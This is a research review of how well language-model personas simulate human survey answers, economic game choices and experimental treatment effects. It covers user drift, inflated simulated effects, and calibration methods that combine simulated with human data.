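| Same answer for everyone | 59.3 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4 | 0.27 |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 | 0.21 |

With the combined material, Claude did well on the survey. Its accuracy was about two-thirds of the way from what always guessing the most common answer would achieve to how often people repeat their own answers. Demographics and a self-written paragraph, which are closest to an ordinary persona prompt, added almost nothing. Accuracy was still 67.1 percent after the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of the interview, so the gain didn't depend on having all of it.

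Claude found the answer in the interview transcript for about one question in ten, and had a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, a person who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Rich descriptions seem to help when they contain something relevant to the question, which fits Ahn and colleagues' data, where personas helped much more with opinions on policy than with other questions.

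In the games, Claude's predictions were no closer to a person's actual choice than the average choice was, whatever information it was given about that person. Its simulated players also stayed closer to the choice that earns the most money than real players did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people value but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. Fine-tuning a model on the participants' data reduced the error to 0.24, mostly because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

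### Personas built from measured behaviour

If interviews miss how people behave when money is involved, researchers can measure that behavior directly and add it to the persona. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) used a survey in which 1,000 Americans had made choices for real money. The survey produced 21 measures for each person, including altruism, patience, dislike of inequality and willingness to punish. Each of 1,000 personas received one person's scores, along with basic demographics, and played a single ultimatum game over 100 coins.

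Without personas, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins, whereas people become gradually more willing to accept as offers rise. With personas, they rejected more of the low offers. Personas reduced the distance between GPT-4o's results and human results by 69 percent for responders, but by only 18 percent for proposers, who have to anticipate someone else's reaction. The other two models also improved more as responders.

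The approach probably succeeded because several of the measures, such as punishment and dislike of having less, almost describe what a responder does. Part of the improvement among proposers may be an artefact. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so a thousand copies of a model with no persona would make much the same offer, and almost any variety in the prompts would bring the distribution closer to the human one. Giving the personas random scores would have been a useful control. The scores also came from different people than the game results did, so the study can show that the panel's distribution became more human, but not that any persona matched the person it was based on.

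Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, inferred the traits from behaviour in the games themselves. Their personas consist only of scores from 1 to 5, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". They searched for the scores that best reproduced 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles, and found that risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough for a close match.

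A close fit to the distribution in one game is not very surprising when researchers can choose the personas to produce it. Jackson and colleagues themselves warn that a good fit doesn't show that the model has captured people's motives.

Their test on individuals is more demanding. For each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, they found the single set of scores that best fitted the person's choices in all but one game, then used it to predict the person's choices in the remaining game. The predictions came close for almost all of these people when compared with a statistical model trained on other people's play in that game. Personas with fixed habits could hardly have predicted the choices this well, because the games differ in their rules and available moves.

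In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton tested their theory-based personas on games nobody had played before. They constructed 883,320 new games and adjusted the agents' instructions to fit human play in a few related ones. In a random sample of 1,500 of the new games, these agents predicted people's first moves better on average than the same model without the added instructions. They also outperformed equilibrium predictions and a standard model of limited strategic reasoning.

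## Simulated treatment effects checked against real experiments

In surveys and trials, researchers change a price, a message or a piece of information and measure the treatment effect, the difference in outcome that the change causes. If people have already taken part in the same experiment, researchers can compare the simulated effect with the effect measured in those people.

### Realistic answers, inaccurate effects

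In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji compared simulated treatment effects with those from a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received one of eleven interventions or none. One intervention described the scientific consensus on climate change, and another asked participants to write a letter to a future generation. Li and Ji gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku a profile of each participant, with details such as age, country, education, household goods and political views. For treated participants, they added the text of the intervention. The models predicted belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by how many trees (up to eight) a participant had planted by completing a work task.

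The table compares the models with two simple regressions fitted to human data. All errors are in points on a 100-point scale.

| | Language models | Simple regressions | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on individual answers | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 | 1.07 |
| Error on treatment effects | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 | 2.10 |

Learning from human answers barely helped the regressions predict individuals, but it halved their error on effects. The real gap in error on effects may be wider than a factor of two, because much of the regressions' error could be noise in the human data. An average country had only about 80 people per condition. If their answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone would put a measured effect almost 4 points from the true one on average.

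Choosing a prompt by how well it reproduced people's answers often made the estimated treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared several prompts using only participants who had received no intervention, as a researcher would have to before running the real trial. The prompt that reproduced answers most accurately included the responses of six similar participants, but it increased the error in estimated effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of action, that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The six participants were in the same condition as the person being simulated, so a lack of information about treated people can't explain the failure.

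Another prompt had the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation, and then to an answer. It reduced the error on effects in 8 of 9 combinations, but choosing the prompt with the most accurate answers would not have consistently selected it. Across countries, the correlation between error on answers and error on effects was only 0.10, so accurate answers in a country were not a reliable sign that the simulation estimated effects well there.

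The simulated people also acted on their beliefs too consistently. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants, but for GPT-4o-mini it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. When Li and Ji reversed the argument of an intervention, the simulated effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, while the effects on action changed inconsistently. This inconsistency may be a problem for studies of incentives, which are usually about what people do. However, the reasoning prompt produced the strongest correlation between belief and action and still gave the best estimates of effects, so the excessive correlation can't be the main source of error.

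Two further climate experiments, with 20,785 participants, also showed no consistent relationship between how accurately the models simulated answers and how accurately they simulated treatment effects. All three models are small and well behind today's best. Li and Ji note that other subjects and larger models may give different results.

### When the treatment changes the person

An earlier experiment on prices revealed a different source of error. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, revised 2025), Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o-mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the usual level, and compared its answers with those of 991 Americans. The Americans bought less as the price rose. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero. The paper's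 first version, from December 2023, had reported implausibly flat demand curves.

To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details that the prompt left open. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for competing products, so the product no longer looked expensive even when its price doubled. These associations are reasonable, because shops with one expensive product often have others, but the experiment was supposed to change one price and hold everything else fixed.

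Lin and colleagues extend this argument to the simulated person and call the problem user drift. In a real trial, participants exist before the treatment, and random assignment gives each condition a similar mix of people. In a simulation, the prompt contains a short description of a person followed by the treatment, and the model infers the rest of the person from both. Different kinds of people encounter different things in the model's training text, so the treatment is evidence about who the person is.

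Let x stand for a type of person who fits the description, and let m₀(x) and m₁(x) be that type's average outcome without and with the treatment. If w(x) is the share of each type in the population, the real effect is

Σ w(x) [m₁(x) − m₀(x)].

In the simulation, the shares can differ between conditions, so the apparent effect is

Σ w₁(x) m₁(x) − Σ w₀(x) m₀(x).

The two match if the treatment leaves the shares of the types at w(x). Otherwise, the comparison combines each type's response to the treatment with a change in the mix of types.

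Drift can hide a response to price. Suppose well-off shoppers buy a product 80 percent of the time at $4 and 60 percent at $6, while shoppers on a tight budget buy it 40 percent of the time at $4 and 20 percent at $6. With equal numbers of each, the purchase rate falls from 60 to 40 percent when the price rises. But if the model produces an even mix of shoppers at $4 and only well-off ones at $6, the rate stays at 60 percent, and the persona seems to ignore the price.

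Drift can also make a response appear where none exists. Lin and colleagues describe a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches, one technical and one more general. Suppose athletes rate any coach 6 out of 10 and other men rate any coach 8. If the technical conversation makes the model write as an athlete three-quarters of the time, and the general one a quarter of the time, the technical coach averages 6.5 and the general coach 7.5. The general coach appears a point better, although athletes and other men each rate the two coaches equally.

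Researchers can't directly observe the person a model infers from a prompt, so Lin and colleagues checked traits that the treatment could not change in a real participant, such as race. They gave personas only an age and a sex, showed them a statement for or against prioritising border security, and asked how important it was to reduce illegal immigration. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked about race, citizenship, political party and other characteristics. If the race a persona reports depends on which statement it read, the model is simulating different people in the two conditions.

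The study measured drift as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions of answers, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Small samples push this figure above zero even without drift. For a trait with two equally likely answers, chance alone produces an average of about 0.10 with 30 trials per condition, as most models received, and about 0.25 with five, as Gemini 3 Flash received.

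Lin and colleagues found substantial drift across six models from 2025 and 2026, both in the survey and in conversations with an AI agent that recommended books or films. Drift in race and citizenship is more convincing evidence than some of their other checks, because a political statement might really change a person's answers to other political questions. Lin and colleagues suspect that better models drift more because they infer context better. Two of the weaker models drifted little in the film conversations, but one of them, Gemma 3 4B, drifted the most in the survey.

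They tried to reduce drift by adding detail to the persona's description. They asked the persona several times in each condition about a trait the description left out, picked one of the answers at random, and added it to the description for both conditions. They then did the same with further traits. Drift fell steadily in the survey and in many of the agent tests, though hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects changed during the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them. However, some of the added traits were close to the outcome, such as whether the persona thought US borders were secure. Fixing that answer leaves less room for persuasion, so part of the change in the estimated effects could have come from the added traits rather than from the reduction in drift.

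The effect on drift depended on the kind of trait added. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift in several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Adding religion and topic-specific questions then reduced it. Lin and colleagues compare this with ordinary statistics, where adjusting for only some of the relevant variables can increase bias. A persona with only an age and a sex may give the model's default answer about political party whatever it reads, while a few more details may make either party plausible, so that the statement decides the answer. Most persona panels rely on generic demographics such as region, income, education and marital status.

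More detail can also distort the decision. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often pay little attention to such comparisons. In another test, they started with 14 demographic characteristics and gradually added psychological and financial ones, for a total of 30. The error in purchase rates first fell and then rose.

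The same problem could affect the games in earlier sections. A persona that cooperates more when δ rises may be responding to the incentive, or the new wording may have led the model to infer a more trusting person. When a persona barely changes, a shift in the inferred person may have offset a real response to the incentive. Repeated runs would not help, because every run in a condition contains the same cue. A simulated effect, large or small, is therefore unreliable without a separate check that the inferred person has stayed the same.

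Gui and Toubia propose telling the model that the price was drawn at random and that the customer doesn't know this. Otherwise, "the price is $6" can mean either that a researcher set the price to $6 or that a customer happened to find it there. The right answers differ because shops with different prices attract different customers, so a prompt that allows both meanings must produce a wrong answer for at least one of them, however good the model is. Their prompt improved predictions for every GPT model they tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, by between 1 and more than 60 percent.

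Errors can remain large even after this improvement. GPT-4o-mini missed human purchase rates by an average of 53 percentage points with the original prompt and 40 with the new one. Training the model further on human answers about other types of product reduced the error to 13 points, or 11 when the researchers also explained the experiment. The new prompt also changed the model's task from being a customer to being "an expert in predicting customer behavior", so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from explaining the randomisation and how much from changing the task.

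### Forecasting an experiment and simulating its subjects

The best evidence for simulated treatment effects comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to simulate how Americans would answer in each condition, then calculated the simulated effects from the differences between conditions.

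The predicted and measured effects were strongly correlated, and the predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. Memory of published results can't explain this correlation, because it stayed high for studies that had not appeared by GPT-4's training cutoff. In a second archive of 15 very large studies, with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

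These results show that simulated answers can respond usefully to a treatment. If user drift is common, it was not strong enough here to hide which interventions worked best. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, and correlation doesn't measure this error because multiplying every prediction by three would leave the correlation unchanged.

The overestimates made GPT-4's raw predictions nearly useless for estimating the size of an effect. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed 156 comparisons from the archive for which the original researchers had stated hypotheses. The raw predictions had only 10 percent less squared error than predicting no effect every time. Rescaling each prediction by a factor estimated from the other studies raised the reduction to 66 percent. We would expect roughly these figures if the raw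 predictions were typically about 1.9 times as large as they should have been. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained useful information about the relative sizes of effects, but results from human experiments were needed to set the scale.

Other evidence suggests that simulations also find effects where people show none. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. The models also produced statistically significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. Persona collapse could contribute to this, because a small difference between averages is more likely to be statistically significant when answers vary little.

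Simulating an experiment's subjects is different from asking a model to forecast the result. A model making a forecast can consider all the conditions at once and use general knowledge, such as how large the effects of messages tend to be, without representing any particular person. A simulated participant sees one condition and gives one answer, so researchers can measure the effect only by comparing many such answers. A model could therefore forecast correctly that cooperation rises with δ even if none of the personas it plays change their choices when δ changes.

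Direct forecasts can be very accurate. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had models forecast the effects in a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. These figures come from a single study, so they provide little evidence of how accuracy varies across studies.

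Simulating people can also produce information that a language model doesn't give when asked directly. In *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024), a language model proposed social scenarios, including an auction, and simulated the people in them. When asked directly what the simulations would show, the model was good at predicting the signs of the effects but unreliable about their sizes. In the auction, the simulated results closely matched economic theory, while the model's direct predictions of the final prices were inaccurate. This comparison does not show whether the simulations or the direct predictions are closer to human behaviour.

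The *Nature* study lies between the two. The researchers calculated its effects from simulated answers but judged them as forecasts of population averages. The strong correlation supports using a panel to rank interventions, but it doesn't show that any one persona responded as the corresponding person would.

### What matching one human effect establishes

Shao and colleagues show that a simulation can often match a human treatment effect without responding to the treatment at all. If a message barely changes people's intentions, a simulation that gives the same answers with or without the message will match the human result. A match alone is therefore not enough to show that the simulation responds correctly.

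Researchers usually define a match with a margin, m. The simulation passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the simulated and human effects lies entirely within ±m. Shao and colleagues compare it with a rule that always predicts zero. If the measured human effect is b and its standard error is SE, that rule passes whenever

|b| + 1.645 × SE < m.

Researchers know every term in this formula before they run the simulation, so they can check in advance whether a pass would mean anything. The human data also limit how close a match they can confirm. Even a perfect simulation can't pass when m is at or below 1.645 × SE, if it is independent of the human sample.

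Shao and colleagues applied this check to GPT-4's predictions in the archive, using a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, but always predicting zero would have passed on 42 of those 58. A simulation with GPT-4's level of noise and no response to any treatment would be expected to pass on about 61, so GPT-4's 58 passes are no evidence that it responds to treatments. The 16 comparisons on which GPT-4 passed and the zero prediction failed are much better evidence, because the same simulation would produce fewer than two of these.

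Shao and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model far more capable than GPT-4, on two experiments about climate attitudes. In the first, 4,003 Americans either learned or did not learn that 79 percent of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The second gave 3,361 people in 11 countries the figure for their own country. The researchers built a persona from each participant's answers before the treatment and ran it through both conditions. The table gives the main results in standard deviations of the human answers.

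| | People | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in intentions, US | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Change in intentions, 11 countries | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Change in beliefs about others' views, US | 0.351 | 0.065 |
| Extra change in beliefs per unit of earlier overestimate, US | −0.182 | −0.162 |
| Extra change in beliefs per unit of earlier overestimate, 11 countries | −0.081 | −0.096 |

Claude matched both effects on intentions within the margin of 0.1, but a prediction of zero would have matched them too. For the US experiment, the left side of the formula is 0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.053. Two open models also matched the US effect, even though their simulated effects had the opposite sign.

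The last two rows give clearer evidence that Claude responded to the message. People who had underestimated others' support the most should revise their beliefs upwards the most, which makes the figures negative. Claude reproduced this pattern in both experiments, which a simulation that ignored the message would not have done. But in the US experiment, its average change in beliefs was less than a fifth of the human change. The message raised estimates among both more and less mistaken people, while Claude mainly reproduced the difference between the two groups.

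Shao and colleagues singled out the comparison of average beliefs after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. Claude also identified the US experiment in all 20 test calls, although it did not reproduce the 79 percent figure. Still, the result is useful because a newer model responded in the right direction but too weakly, whereas GPT-4 inflated effects. A researcher therefore can't correct every simulation by shrinking its effects.

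A ceiling can cause the same kind of error. In another experiment, groups of five people with an AI facilitator to help them share information mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without one. Claude's simulated groups already mentioned 27.24 of the 30 available facts without a facilitator, so they could gain at most 2.76, less than the average human effect. The facilitator's measured effect on them was 1.02 facts.

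### Combining simulated and human answers

When simulated effects are too large or too small, a researcher can measure the error with human data and correct for it. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration and contrast it with treating simulated and human participants as interchangeable.

Substituting simulated responses directly for human ones requires strong assumptions. The model must not have learned the relevant experiments from its training data, or its accuracy on them may not carry over to new ones. Its errors must also not change the estimate of interest, but small errors in each condition can add up to a large error in the estimated effect. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels predicted with 90 percent accuracy biased a regression estimate by about 30 percent. To know that the errors were harmless, a researcher would need to know so much about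 people already that the simulation would be unnecessary.

Calibration instead uses simulated answers to reduce the noise in a human experiment. One common method, prediction-powered inference, needs simulated answers for the human participants and for a much larger sample of profiles. For a treatment effect, the estimate is

human effect − λ × (simulated effect for the participants − simulated effect for the large sample).

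The number λ controls how much weight the simulation receives, and researchers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose a human experiment finds an effect of 5 points, while the model predicts 9 for the same participants and 8 for the large sample. With λ = 1, the estimate is 5 − (9 − 8) = 4. The predictions suggest that the participants happened to be slightly more responsive than the population, so the method lowers the human estimate by a point.

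The model's exaggeration doesn't bias this estimate if both groups of profiles come from the same population. The two simulated effects are then equal on average, and their difference only reflects which people happened to take part. User drift also cancels if it affects both groups equally. When the predictions are useless, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate is close to the human result.

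These guarantees hold only if the participants and the additional profiles represent the same population, or the researcher knows how to reweight them. The model also must not have been trained on either sample, and there must be enough human data to estimate the correction. A related method, design-based supervised learning, starts from the simulated estimate and requires the researcher to know the probability that each profile receives a human answer. Other methods model the simulation's error directly and work only if that error model is accurate.

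Adding simulated answers to human data has so far improved precision only modestly. Hullman and colleagues report a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was as precise as one from at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent. Under the standard formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human answers. The personas that Ahn and colleagues built from full survey records accounted for only 4.4 percent of the differences between people. At that level, even unlimited simulated answers would increase the effective sample size by less than 5 percent.

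Gains in precision also depend on how researchers combine the predictions with human data. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several methods improve precision, including ones that weight the predictions separately in each condition. They also provide software for dividing a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. Like Hullman and colleagues, they use the predictions alongside human participants because they consider simulated replacements unreliable.

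Calibration improves the estimate of an average effect under conditions that real people have experienced. It doesn't make the individual personas more accurate, and a calibrated estimate of how shoppers respond to a $6 price still requires data from some real shoppers who saw that price.
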